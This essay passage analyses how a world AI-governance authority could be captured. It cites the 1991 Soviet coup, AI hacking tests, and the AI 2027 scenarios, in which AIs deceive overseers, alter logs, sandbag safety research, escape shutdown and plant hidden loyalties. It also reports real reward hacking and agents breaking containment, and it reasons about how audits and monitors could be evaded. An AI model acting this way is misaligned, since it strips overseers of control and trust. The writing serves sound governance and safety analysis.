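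General Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, later claimed that he had changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless. It is unclear whether he supported the coup. Tsypkin counts him among its supporters, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) had corrected its own report that he was one, because nobody had established it and Gorbachev denied it.

The plotters had therefore paralyzed the president's control of nuclear weapons, but there is no good evidence that they gained that control themselves. However, the generals may not have needed a briefcase to launch the weapons. The head of the Soviet defense industry commission said the General Staff could retaliate without the president's permission, and The Moscow Times quotes the prosecutor as concluding that the top generals of the army and KGB were in control. But the colonel in Moscow testified that the whole system was disabled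 without the president's terminal. If he was wrong, generals who chose to use the arsenal could have done so without the president.

The coup collapsed after three days because Boris Yeltsin's government in the Russian republic resisted it and important commanders would not support it. Gorbachev regained his nuclear link only after he returned to Moscow early on 22 August. No foreign army intervened. The people who defeated the plotters belonged to the same state but did not take orders from them. This suggests that a centralized government can sometimes correct itself if it leaves other people enough independent power.

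The danger still worried outsiders after the plotters were in jail. On 2 September, US Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev who had controlled the weapons and was not reassured by the answer (National Security Archive, 2021). Tsypkin thinks the technical barriers were strong and the weakness was political. One security service could isolate the president, and military officers were so used to fearing it that they went along. Yeltsin later broke up the KGB. When Vladimir Putin reunited some of the pieces, he kept separate the agency that guards the president and runs his communications.

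### From human captors to a world authority

These cases don't show how often captures succeed, because they include only captures that were discovered. The captures stayed hidden for seven months in Athens and for a year or more in the United States, which is better evidence that hidden captures can last than that somebody always finds them.

They also provide only indirect evidence about irreversibility, because a direct test would require a world government, and there has never been one. In each case, a supplier, a government or a rival leader whom the intruders did not control helped end the intrusion. A world authority without such people would plausibly be in serious trouble. But the cases do not show that nobody within the authority could recover it, and the Soviet case gives some reason to think they might.

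The human captors also had weaknesses that an AI might not share. Gennady Yanaev, the vice president whom the Soviet plotters put forward as leader, was drunk throughout the coup, and his hands shook when he faced journalists. Officers could see that he might lose, which gave them reason to fear being punished for obeying him. A competent AI captor could keep its plans secret until it no longer needed to win over hesitant officers.

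Even a human who captured the authority might need fewer people's help in future. Bostrom notes that a ruler who killed much of his own population today would provoke revolts and wreck his economy, but that a centralized AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. He adds that such a ruler would have less reason to kill anyone, because he would already be safe and rich. But the commanders who blocked the Soviet plotters could do so only because the plotters needed people like them to launch the missiles.

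## How an AI could capture a central authority

An AI trying to capture a world authority might need far fewer helpers than the Soviet plotters did, and those helpers might not know what they were helping with. It could gain control in roughly four ways:

- Intrusion. The AI breaks into the authority's computers and takes over whatever they control.
- Influence. It persuades, bribes or blackmails the authority's officials, who then make the decisions it wants.
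- Running the system. The authority itself gives the AI the job of reading its monitoring data or carrying out its orders.
- Hidden loyalty. The AI appears to work for the authority but secretly serves a human faction, which becomes the real captor.

An AI could combine these methods, for example by breaking in and then blackmailing an official with what it found. But they require very different abilities, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Crashing the authority's computers would stop it from working but wouldn't give the AI control of it.

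### Breaking into the computers

An intruder has to get into the network, move from machine to machine until it controls the important ones, and stay there once people start looking for it. In a body that shuts down illegal data centers, the important machines would be those that keep the register of chips, collect readings from each site and send orders.

In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The institute had built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimated that people would need 20 hours to carry out the attack. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking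 exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives a later figure of 6 in 10, from an update of 13 May, but the difference could easily be luck. The same second-hand account says Mythos was the first frontier model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. Newer models have come out since, so these results probably understate what AI could do by the end of 2026.

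The bigger limitation is that the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The Decoder points out that this leaves open whether Mythos could do the same to a well-protected real system.

For a rough estimate of how much defenders could matter, suppose they had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. The intruder would get past them all about 19 percent of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). If it also had only a 30 percent chance of completing the attack on an undefended network, its overall chance would be about 6 percent. If defenders had a 10 percent chance of stopping it at each step, its overall chance would be about 1 percent. Real steps aren't independent, and a careful intruder would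 be harder to detect than one with no reason to hide. The intruders in Athens and the Salt Typhoon hackers went unnoticed for months or years, so even 5 percent may be too high for some defenders.

The British test also measured the model's ability to attack, not its inclination to do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute as saying the model "was explicitly directed and given network access" to attack. The OpenAI agents that escaped containment and broke into another company in the summer of 2026 are better evidence that AI systems may attack targets their developers never approved.

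In June 2026 an unnamed US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computers within hours, but that this didn't mean it could have exploited them in that time, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic ran the tests with US intelligence agencies as part of Project Glasswing, an initiative to find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers use them. A world authority could use AI in the same way, so better hacking ability can help the defender as well as the intruder.

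It would be hard to restrict AI hacking ability to a few trusted groups. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good" at it. Many of the signatories already used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. An authority would therefore have to expect capable attackers from several sources, whatever any one developer did.

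This evidence shows little about whether an AI could keep control. The simulated attack ended once the model had taken over the network. In a real authority, staff would then start disconnecting machines, restoring backups and telephoning member governments. To keep control, an intruder would have to survive these measures or prevent anyone from seeing a reason to take them.

### Influencing the officials

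An AI that wanted to control the authority through its officials would need to be in regular contact with them, understand well what each of them wants, and be useful enough that they keep asking for its advice.

AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast from 2025, describes how an AI might capture a central authority. A company called OpenBrain builds Agent-5, an AI that pretends to share its makers' goals. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access, and almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. Its advice is better than anyone else's, though it arguably plays down the case for actions that would hurt its own interests. It also arranges exchanges of favors between politicians, for instance by telling one that a senator might support her plans if she supported the senator's. It rarely uses blackmail, and only as a last resort when it is extremely sure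 that nobody will catch it.

AI 2027 avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. It suggests that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the story easier to believe, because human lobbyists often shift the decisions of public bodies without breaking into anything.

An AI would have an advantage over any lobbyist because it could advise everyone at once. Suppose an authority's 15-member council decides by majority. If each member has a 20 percent chance of being wrong about a proposal, and they judge it independently, the chance that at least eight are wrong is only about 0.4 percent. If all 15 rely on the same AI adviser and it misleads them in the same way, that chance could be close to 20 percent. The members might still believe they had checked one another's reasoning.

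Officials who resist persuasion may still be too busy to notice what they are approving. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), warns that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people meant to verify its actions. Suppose 40 officials work eight hours a day approving requests from AI systems. At 2,000 requests a day, they can spend almost ten minutes on each. At 200,000, they have less than six seconds for each and end up approving requests without really reading them.

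The DeepMind researchers warn of this risk so that designers will plan for it, but they do not measure how often it happens. Measuring it would be difficult. An experiment can show whether somebody changes his mind after a conversation, but an official who has worked with an AI adviser for a year has seen it be right many times and may have built his career on its advice. He also has colleagues, enemies and a government at home, any of whom might tell him he is making a mistake.

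An AI could exploit the distrust between the countries that supply a world authority's officials, although that distrust should also make the officials harder to win over together. In AI 2027, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments respond by giving their AIs a larger military role. An adviser with a near monopoly on information can turn two suspicious governments against each other without making either trust the other's AI.

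An AI that controlled the authority through influence would also have to keep renewing that influence. Officials retire, lose elections and change their minds, and their replacements may dislike the AI their predecessors relied on. Its control would last only if each new official came to depend on it.

### Running the authority's monitoring system

An authority that used an AI for monitoring would already have given it the data, the passwords and a reason to be in its systems, so the AI would not need to break in or persuade anyone to give it access.

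Worldwide monitoring would probably need AI. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would produce billions of video feeds, far more than people could watch. Monitoring data centers would produce much less data, but still more readings than inspectors could compare around the clock. Inspectors would mostly look at what the AI had flagged, so the AI would largely determine what they knew.

Tomašev and colleagues reach the same problem from a different starting point. They argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of weaker AI agents that divide up tasks and trade with one another, so that the group can do what no member can do alone. They want these agents to work inside a controlled market with gates between it and the outside world. A central directory would tie each agent to a legal owner, a tamper-proof log would record its actions, and automatic circuit breakers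 would slow or halt trading if something looked dangerous. Agents with risky jobs would put down a deposit, which they would lose if they misbehaved.

These controls need some central infrastructure, and Tomašev and colleagues recognize that too much centralization would create a new weakness. Powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might capture the infrastructure and could then disable the safeguards, get around them or, in the worst case, turn them into weapons.

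The proposal devotes only two paragraphs to this danger, but its design suggests how a captor could use the system against rivals. Whoever controlled the directory could cancel a rival's identity and shut it out of the market. Whoever controlled the circuit breakers could stop every competing system while leaving their own running, and whoever controlled the deposits could bankrupt an opponent. A body that can shut down data centers would have similar powers on a larger scale.

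The need for speed increases the risk of capture. The DeepMind researchers suggest that some automated overseers may need permission to stop other agents, because people would react too slowly. This seems reasonable if a dangerous system can copy itself within seconds, but it would also let an AI use the authority's main power before any human had heard about the case.

#### What the AI would have to do

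The AI would need an aim that its employers don't share, whether it developed that aim in training or someone put it there. It would also have to tell tests from real work fairly reliably, and behave well during the tests. Beyond that, it might only have to leave one large training run out of its reports. The developer of that run, or the AI itself, could then go on building a more powerful system while the authority kept everyone else's data centers closed.

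Random checks are more likely to expose an AI that has to falsify many reports than one that has to falsify only one. Suppose human auditors recheck 1 percent of the daily reports that the AI has cleared. If the AI hides something that appears in only one report, it has a 99 percent chance of escaping detection. If a forbidden training run lasts 100 days and the AI has to falsify a report on each of them, the auditors have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one false report. These figures assume that the auditors can see the original readings, since auditors who see only the AI's summary could recheck every case and find nothing.

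The strongest available model would be the authority's best tool for spotting a hidden data center, but also the hardest to check. A weaker, better understood model would be easier to trust, but a strong rogue AI could fool it more easily. Tomašev and colleagues think weaker AI systems may be able to oversee stronger ones, but say this needs more research as the stronger systems approach AGI.

They also expect advanced agents to learn where the limits are and stay just below them, so they recommend that monitors keep some triggers secret. This helps against the agents under surveillance but not against the AI doing the surveillance, which would have to know the triggers to do its job.

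#### Two stories about AI overseers

In AI 2027, OpenBrain puts Agent-4, Agent-5's predecessor, in charge of the company's cybersecurity because it is a superhuman hacker and the company is afraid of Chinese spies. Copies of the older Agent-3 read every line of code Agent-4 writes and report anything suspicious, but Agent-4 is much smarter than they are.

The company's researchers find warning signs. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, almost as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. They also find signs in its internal activity that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But each sign could have an innocent explanation, and a rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. It then builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 designs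 much of the system meant to monitor it.

The follow-up, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a scenario in which several companies are closely matched and Agent-4 expects its makers to shut it down. Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's security, so it escapes by letting the next Chinese attempt to steal it succeed and hiding the evidence.

The US government then orders Agent-4 and a competitor's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. The Department of Energy oversees the testing, but the AIs carry it out, including tests that no human team could have designed unaided. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already altered its own logs, and it draws attention to anything in Elara-3's record that looks bad. The human scientists end up with ambiguous results.

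In the story, the White House orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down without proof that it is dangerous, because it more likely than not is. It is easy to forget, when discussing how an AI might deceive its overseers, that they can act without proof. But they act too late, because a copy is already in China.

These are stories by people who already thought such events were plausible. They are most useful for showing what has to go wrong, and both rely on an AI that hides its aim for months and judges very well what its overseers will notice. The evidence from real models is more modest. AI 2027 cites OpenAI researchers who found that one of their most advanced models had cheated its grading system during training. They caught it partly because it had written "let's hack" in its working notes. This supports the idea that an AI can learn to satisfy a checker instead of doing the job, though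 in this case the model left signs of its cheating that its overseers could read.

#### Switching the overseer off

The most obvious safeguard is to stop using an AI that people no longer trust. This was still possible in June 2026, when the US government, for reasons unrelated to a rogue AI, ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026), citing The New York Times, adds that the National Security Agency, the main US electronic spying agency, had lost access to Mythos amid the company's dispute with the government.

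The same episode shows why people might hesitate. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the government wanted it to withdraw the order, arguing that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" while adversaries were advancing quickly. If a world authority did all its monitoring with one AI, an official who suspected that AI would have to weigh the suspicion against the certainty that switching it off would leave the world's data centers unmonitored. The committee in AI 2027 faces much the same choice when it votes to keep Agent-4.

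National intelligence services could still check the authority's reports, but how much protection this gave would depend on whether they used different AI systems to read their own data.

### Consensus-1

AI 2027 goes on to describe an AI that becomes something close to a world authority itself. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the race continues, and by 2029 the United States and China have filled their arsenals with weapons their AIs designed.

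The two AIs then propose a peace agreement under which both countries will replace their AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to help both countries, and everyone else, flourish. The American and Chinese AIs design it together, along with the hardware it runs on, and the United States replaces its old systems under international monitoring. But the agreement is really a deal between Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart. Consensus-1 inherits the aims of both and has no rival. It waits until it is sure of winning, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

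The proposal is clever in that neither country has to trust the other, because cheating gets more dangerous as the replacement goes on. A government that breaks the agreement when the work is 30 percent complete has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as everything its opponent has. The new AI would also search for hidden data centers in both countries. This is close to ideal for someone who wants an enforceable treaty against dangerous AI.

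The arrangement depends entirely on being able to make a superintelligence follow the treaty. According to the scenario, anyone who could make such an AI obey a set of written principles could also make it obey a treaty. In the story nobody can, and the governments leave the superintelligence's design to the AIs whose loyalty is in doubt.

Consensus-1, which people sometimes use as an example of a rogue AI capturing a world authority, better illustrates how capture could become irreversible than how it would begin. It serves the two AIs from the beginning, so there is no honest authority to capture. The agreement removes the possibility that the two AIs might fight, weaken each other or reveal each other's plans. But the story doesn't show that keeping power divided would have been enough, because Agent-5 had already won over the American government and subverted its own monitors while the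 two countries were still separate and hostile.

An AI of the same name seems to have a different role in the follow-up scenario. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog describes it as an impartial arbiter that enforces a treaty designed by humans, and objects that this would still end human agency. The reader's worry applies even without capture, because an arbiter that did exactly what the treaty required might still leave nobody able to change the treaty later.

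### Secretly serving a human faction

An AI has a hidden loyalty if it appears to work for one party but is secretly built to favor another. The loyalty might be planted by a government, a few executives or a single engineer. If the developer planted it, the AI would not be rogue in the usual sense, because it would be doing what its maker intended, but the authority would still have lost control of its own decisions.

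Such an AI would have to recognize the rare situations that matter to its faction, favor the faction in those situations, and otherwise behave normally, but it would not need any ambitions of its own. For example, a monitoring AI might overlook one country's data centers or always find a reason to inspect its rival's.

Ordinary testing could easily miss a model's hidden loyalty to a faction. If the loyalty affects one case in a million, testers who try 100,000 random cases have only about a 10 percent chance of finding one. Good testers would concentrate on cases in which somebody had a motive to cheat. They could also study the model's internals and training data. But a faction that knew how the tests worked could choose a trigger that the testers were unlikely to think of.

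Some experimental evidence suggests that training can produce a disposition of this sort. AI 2027 mentions work in which Anthropic got a model to learn a strategy for pleasing the system that scored it. The model took biased actions because it thought they would earn a reward, even though they did not. Pleasing a scoring system is very different from being loyal to a political faction, and the result is little evidence that such loyalty could or could not survive years of use in an institution full of suspicious people.

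The faction would also have to plant the loyalty without honest colleagues noticing, and the loyalty would have to survive every later round of training. Each engineer involved could expose the plot. That risk falls if AI systems do most of the work of building new ones. Agent-4, for example, plants a hidden loyalty to itself in Agent-5 without needing any human engineer to keep the secret.

A world authority would be especially exposed to this kind of suspicion, because only a few companies build the most capable models and each is subject to some government. The events of June 2026 would worry any country that had to rely on an American model. According to Reuters, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated by placing the company on a national security blacklist. The dispute was public and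 does not suggest a hidden loyalty, but a government with that power might also pressure a developer privately, and a company that gave in would have no reason to announce it.

The human faction might not stay in charge either. It would be relying on an AI it had trained to deceive the people employing it, and it would be no better able than the authority to verify that the AI was loyal. If the AI's real aims differed from both the faction's and the authority's, the faction would have done the difficult work of getting a rogue AI into the monitoring system.

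### Whether control of the computers is control of the institution

Skeptics can reply that breaking into an institution's computers doesn't give an AI command of the institution. Suppose an AI sends a forged order to close a data center in Brazil. The operators call the authority, whose staff have never heard of the order. Brazil's government asks when the council voted on it. Within an hour, everyone knows about the break-in, and the intruder's access is much less useful. The wiretappers in Athens and the Soviet plotters faced a similar limit.

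Hacking skill alone would probably not be enough for an AI to capture a central authority. An authority consists largely of people who recognize certain orders as valid, and an intruder does not gain that recognition by stealing a password. In the scenario "AI 2027", even Agent-5, which is far more capable than any existing system, decides against an open coup in late 2027 because humans could probably still shut it down.

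The reply gets weaker as people do less of the work. If the authority could switch off chips remotely, a forged command would take effect before anyone could telephone, and the intruder could use the same power against the people who might respond. The same is true if automated overseers can halt other AI systems without asking anyone. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how the authority would operate, and it could be settled case by case by looking at how many people must act before an order takes effect.

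Checking that orders are genuine also matters less if the AI works through officials or runs the monitoring. The AI would have changed what the council believed, so the council would really have voted for the orders, and the staff would confirm them over the telephone.

The evidence is strongest for capture by breaking into computer systems, which is also the kind the reply addresses best. Mythos Preview took over an undefended simulated network, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, but neither went on to govern anything. The case that an AI could mislead officials or quietly shape an authority's monitoring rests mostly on reasoning and fiction. The lack of a known example is only mildly reassuring, because a successful capture of this kind would look like an institution doing its normal work, but it is also no reason to think one has already happened.

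## Whether one target is easier to take than many

An AI could hack, mislead or infiltrate a national government in much the same ways as a world authority. Critics of a world authority therefore have to show that it would be easier for an AI to capture than the governments that would otherwise stand in the AI's way. Whether it would be easier depends on which of two failures the critics are worried about.

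A leak happens when one lax state lets a rogue AI arise, and a capture happens when the AI takes over those who would stop it. Having many independent states makes leaks more likely but captures harder. People often confuse the two because either could end with a rogue AI in charge. If ten villages each maintain a stretch of the same dike, one negligent village can flood them all. But a swindler who needs six of the ten village heads to sign away their land has a harder job than one who needs a single signature.

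### Ten states or one authority

Suppose, for illustration, that ten states can build dangerous AI, and each has a 2 percent chance of a leak over the next decade, independently of the others. If one leak is fatal, the world is safe only if all ten states avoid one, so the risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 percent. A world authority with a one-in-twenty chance of failing over the same decade would reduce the risk to 5 percent.

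The authority carries less risk overall, even though it is less reliable than any single state, because any of the ten states could fail. With only two capable states, the risk would be 4 percent, and the authority would slightly increase it. With three, the risk would be 5.9 percent. Cheaper training would let more countries build dangerous AI, which would strengthen this argument for an authority but also make its job harder.

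An authority would still have to police the same ten states. To bring the total risk of a leak down to 5 percent, it would have to cut each state's risk from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent, preventing roughly three leaks in four. If it prevented only half, the total risk would be 9.6 percent.

A single authority can be a greater risk than many states even if it is much harder to capture than any one of them. Suppose a rogue AI already exists and must capture at least six of ten states before the others can no longer stop it. If it has an independent 20 percent chance of capturing each state, its chance of capturing at least six is about 0.6 percent. A 5 percent chance of capturing a single authority would be about eight times as high.

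The answer changes quickly with the number of states the AI needs:

| States the AI has to capture, out of ten | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% |
| 2 | 62.4% |
| 3 | 32.2% |
| 4 | 12.1% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 0.6% |

With these figures, the authority is safer if the AI could overpower the rest of the world by taking any four states, and more dangerous if it needs five. But states are very unequal, and only two of the nearly two hundred may matter. If the AI had to take both the United States and China to overpower everyone else, its chance would be 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. If either one were enough, its chance would be 36 percent.

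How well each state defends itself matters too. If the AI had a 30 percent chance of capturing each state, its chance of capturing at least six would be 4.7 percent, almost the same as its chance of capturing the authority. At 40 percent per state, it would be 16.6 percent. Small governments with poor computer security could easily be that much weaker than an authority that can hire top experts.

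### Failures with a shared cause

These sums assume that each state falls or holds out independently of the rest. They leave out common-mode failure, in which one shared cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail. If all ten states monitor their data centers with the same AI model, a hidden loyalty in that model could compromise all ten at once, and the AI wouldn't have to capture six governments one at a time. A flaw in a chip or security program that they all use could have the same effect.

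If there is also a 5 percent chance of a common-mode failure that lets the AI capture all ten states at once, the risk of capture rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0064, or about 5.6 percent, which is slightly higher than the authority's 5 percent. Having ten states stops being an advantage once the chance of common-mode failure reaches about 4.4 percent. Better defenses in each country would hardly help, because even if the AI could never capture a state separately, the 5 percent risk would remain.

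But this comparison is fair only if the authority's 5 percent risk already includes the shared flaw. An authority would probably buy the same chips as everybody else and use one of the same leading models. If the shared flaw poses an additional 5 percent risk to the authority, its total risk rises to 9.8 percent, and the ten states are safer again.

For leaks, failing together is an advantage. If each of ten states has a 2 percent chance of a leak, the risk of at least one leak is 18.3 percent if they fail independently, but 2 percent if they always fail at the same time. It could therefore make sense for states to share a good safety test for new AI systems but use different AI models to watch for trouble.

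An attack on one state can also change the others' chances of being captured, even if they share no flaw. An AI that captured one government could use that government's spies and data centers against the next. But a failed attack that became public would put the others on guard. Many independent states are therefore a much better defense against an AI whose attacks they can detect than against one they don't notice.

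### Whether every leak would be fatal

The leak example assumes that the rest of the world could never contain a rogue AI once one country had let it loose. The result depends heavily on that assumption, which is easiest to see by including leaks and captures in the same calculation. This calculation assumes a 5 percent chance that the authority misses a leak and a separate 5 percent chance that it is captured. It uses the earlier figures for the ten states and excludes common-mode failure.

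If every leak is fatal, the total risk is 18.8 percent with ten states and 9.8 percent with the authority. If three leaks in ten are fatal, both risks are about 6.4 percent. If one in ten is fatal, the ten states are safer, with a total risk of 2.6 percent compared with 5.5 percent for the authority.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but they help show what people would have to find out: how many states could cause a leak, how often the others could contain one, how many governments an AI would need to control, and how much those governments' defenses have in common. Researchers have discussed several of these points in a narrower dispute about whether the United States should have one AGI project or several.

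### One Western AGI project

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) considers what would happen if the US government merged the country's AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. "Western" mostly means American here, because Forethought assumes that nobody outside the United States and China is likely to build AGI soon.

A merger would give attackers fewer targets. The merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and probably the government's best protection.

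A single project would also be a more valuable target. Forethought expects that a merger could provoke more serious attacks, and earlier ones, before the project had finished building its defenses. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that favors having several AI powers, similarly describes single points of failure as "irresistible honeytraps". It also warns of a danger from inside, because a position of ultimate power attracts ruthless people who will fight one another to get it.

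Forethought concludes that a single project's model would be harder to steal but more people would try hard to steal it, so the overall effect is unclear. A merger would probably do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have an even stronger motive.

The note also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Should there be just one western AGI project*. One reader there objected that the motive for theft should depend on how capable the model is, not on who owns it. A merged project might reach a given capability sooner, but at that capability it would be better protected. One of the Forethought researchers replied that a merger would itself convince China that AGI was the one thing that mattered and that the United States intended to dominate. This seems plausible, but it depends on why the United States merged its projects. A merger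 to beat China would alarm China more than one to make AI safe.

A merged project could even have more weak points if it were large enough. The same researcher imagined the government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000. If each employee had a 0.1 percent chance of passing secrets to a foreign power, the chance of at least one spy would rise from 26 to 63 percent. Another reader thought this was the wrong comparison because, for the same total resources, a single project has less to check, such as one set of software libraries instead of three.

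Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, expected several projects to be less secure than one because some companies would care less about security than others. In his example, whose numbers he admits are made up, hackers have a 50 percent chance of breaking into a single project. If they had to divide their efforts among three projects, their chance of breaking into each might fall to 33 percent, but their chance of breaking into at least one would rise to 70 percent. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance for each fell to about 21 percent.

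Stealing a model is like a leak because it only has to happen once. Scher's example also assumes that all three projects have equally good models. He calls that a bad assumption, but points out that several projects balance one another's power only if it is roughly true. The more evenly matched the projects are, the more places a thief can steal a leading model from.

The Forethought researcher agreed that one project would probably be more secure, but thought it mattered more whether several could be secure enough. She expected that the US government could provide very strong security for two to five projects.

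### Fewer people who could expose wrongdoing

Forethought worries mainly about concentrated power, which is closer to capture than to a leak. Competing companies have experts who understand the technology, and they have a motive to expose one another's misconduct. With one project, fewer outsiders could tell whether somebody had given the AI a secret loyalty. Forethought also expects a single project to work more closely with the government, which would make it harder for either to act as a check on the other.

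Forethought notes that fierce competition might make it easier for chief executives to justify skipping the checks that would catch a secret loyalty. But a company's rivals can keep looking for misconduct even if its managers don't want them to.

A single project would have less reason to sell its best AI. Companies sell advanced services because their competitors will if they don't. A monopoly could keep its strongest models for itself, which would leave the rest of society less able to resist it. Rules could require the project to share access, but Forethought thinks such rules are less robust than competition because a powerful project could ignore them or get them changed.

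Merging the American projects might not reduce racing overall. It would end the race between US companies, and pooling their chips might give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might merge its own projects in response. Forethought's best guess is that the race between the two countries would get worse, and it thinks regulation could reduce much of the harm from racing between American companies without a merger.

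The note concludes that centralizing is probably net bad because of the risks from concentrated power, but calls this "very uncertain". It also argues that no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good. According to the note, its guess could be wrong if, for example, only a single project could be secure enough, regulation wouldn't slow the American companies, or China wouldn't speed up as much as expected.

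Forethought also points out that either arrangement will only go well if the US government does a good job, whether it runs one project or regulates several. Five companies under one incompetent regulator are less independent than they look, because the regulator's mistakes can affect all of them at once. Forethought thinks that whether an arrangement is done well or badly matters much more than the number of projects.

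### Whether Forethought underrates AI takeover

The note puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from what people intended, below 10 percent. It acknowledges that many others give higher estimates, and that it includes no model of how this risk compares with the risk from concentrated power.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion thought the argument depended on that low figure. In this reader's view, concentration of power among humans matters only if humans still have the power. If the first very capable AI is likely to take over, the quality of that AI matters, not how many competitors it has. The reader didn't want the Department of Defense or a private corporation to control humanity's future, but would prefer almost any human group to humans losing control.

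Whether a merger into a single authority is worthwhile depends partly on how likely AI takeover already is. As a rough calculation, suppose a merger adds 4 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship but cuts the risk of AI takeover by a quarter, and that the two outcomes would be equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 8 percent, the merger lowers it by 2 points and isn't worthwhile. If it starts at 40 percent, the merger lowers it by 10 points and clearly is.

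The Forethought researcher replied that a higher risk of takeover wouldn't settle the matter, because a merger might increase that risk by intensifying the race with China. In that case, a starting risk of 40 percent would make the merger look even worse. She also said it isn't obvious that a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one. Better evidence about China could resolve much of the first disagreement, but the second is mostly about values.

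Another commenter thought Forethought had missed the most important consideration, that centralizing would greatly slow AI down. The commenter argued that nuclear fusion research had slowed drastically after it was centralized, though others disputed that history. Forethought had counted bureaucracy as a disadvantage because it might shorten the American lead, but the same delay is a benefit to someone who thinks researchers need more time to make AI safe.

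#### One bad apple or one good one

Scher applies Bostrom's urn to AI projects. Each attempt to build AGI draws a ball, and some of the balls are misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. He thinks one bad draw could be catastrophic because it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it. People die easily and permanently, and an AI might gain control by threatening a small number of them. He also thinks it wouldn't help much to produce a well-behaved AI three months before somebody else produces a dangerous one.

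The opposing argument also starts from the chance that any one AI is safe. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay, supposes that any given superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human interests. Humanity then has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome if there is just one, but if there are very many, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. The essay considers having many probably safer.

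The arithmetic behind both arguments is correct. If ten independent systems each have a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent, and at least one is almost certainly not aligned. Whether ten systems are better than one depends on whether the aligned systems could protect people from the others. The systems may also not be independent, because developers who use similar training methods may all make the same mistake.

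Scher doubts that aligned systems could keep up. He expects that once superintelligent AIs exist, a century of technological progress could happen in about five years and would include many lethal inventions. The aligned AIs would have to find a defense against each one in time. If there were five such inventions and each defense had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all five defenses would work would be only 59 percent.

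A Forethought researcher answered that "one good apple saves the bunch" is as plausible as the idea that one bad apple spoils it. A single responsible company could find and share a way to align AI, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking AI, or show that safe methods can be commercially viable. Scher estimated that each of these, if it happened, would have about a 75, 30 and 20 percent chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk. But he doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors.

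The researcher concluded that, now and for the next few years, the benefit of having at least one good project among several far outweighs the risk of having a bad one. But this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and able to design weapons that could end the world. If so, the best number of projects may change over time. Several companies could be useful while everyone is still learning how to make AI safe, but dangerous once any of them could build something the rest couldn't contain.

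The two came a little closer to agreeing in 2025, after several companies released models that lied to their users and people kept using them. Scher took this as some evidence that customers wouldn't force companies to be careful. The Forethought researcher agreed, and had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

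### From a national project to a world authority

Forethought worries that merging the American projects would reduce outside scrutiny. China's developers, other governments and the American courts would still be outside the merged project. The loss of scrutiny would be much more serious under a world authority with the only advanced AI, because it would have no foreign rivals.

One of the Forethought researchers wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the argument for combining the American and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the argument for combining only the American ones. The US government can regulate a race between its own companies, but nobody can do the same for a race between the United States and China. A joint project would remove the danger that a merger in one country speeds up the other. But the researcher thought a joint project would lack most of the security benefits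 of a national merger, and another researcher thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree.

Readers disagreed about the security of a joint project. The states most able to steal its model would mostly be members, and one reader hoped this would give them no reason to attack the project. But members might try to seize control from inside.

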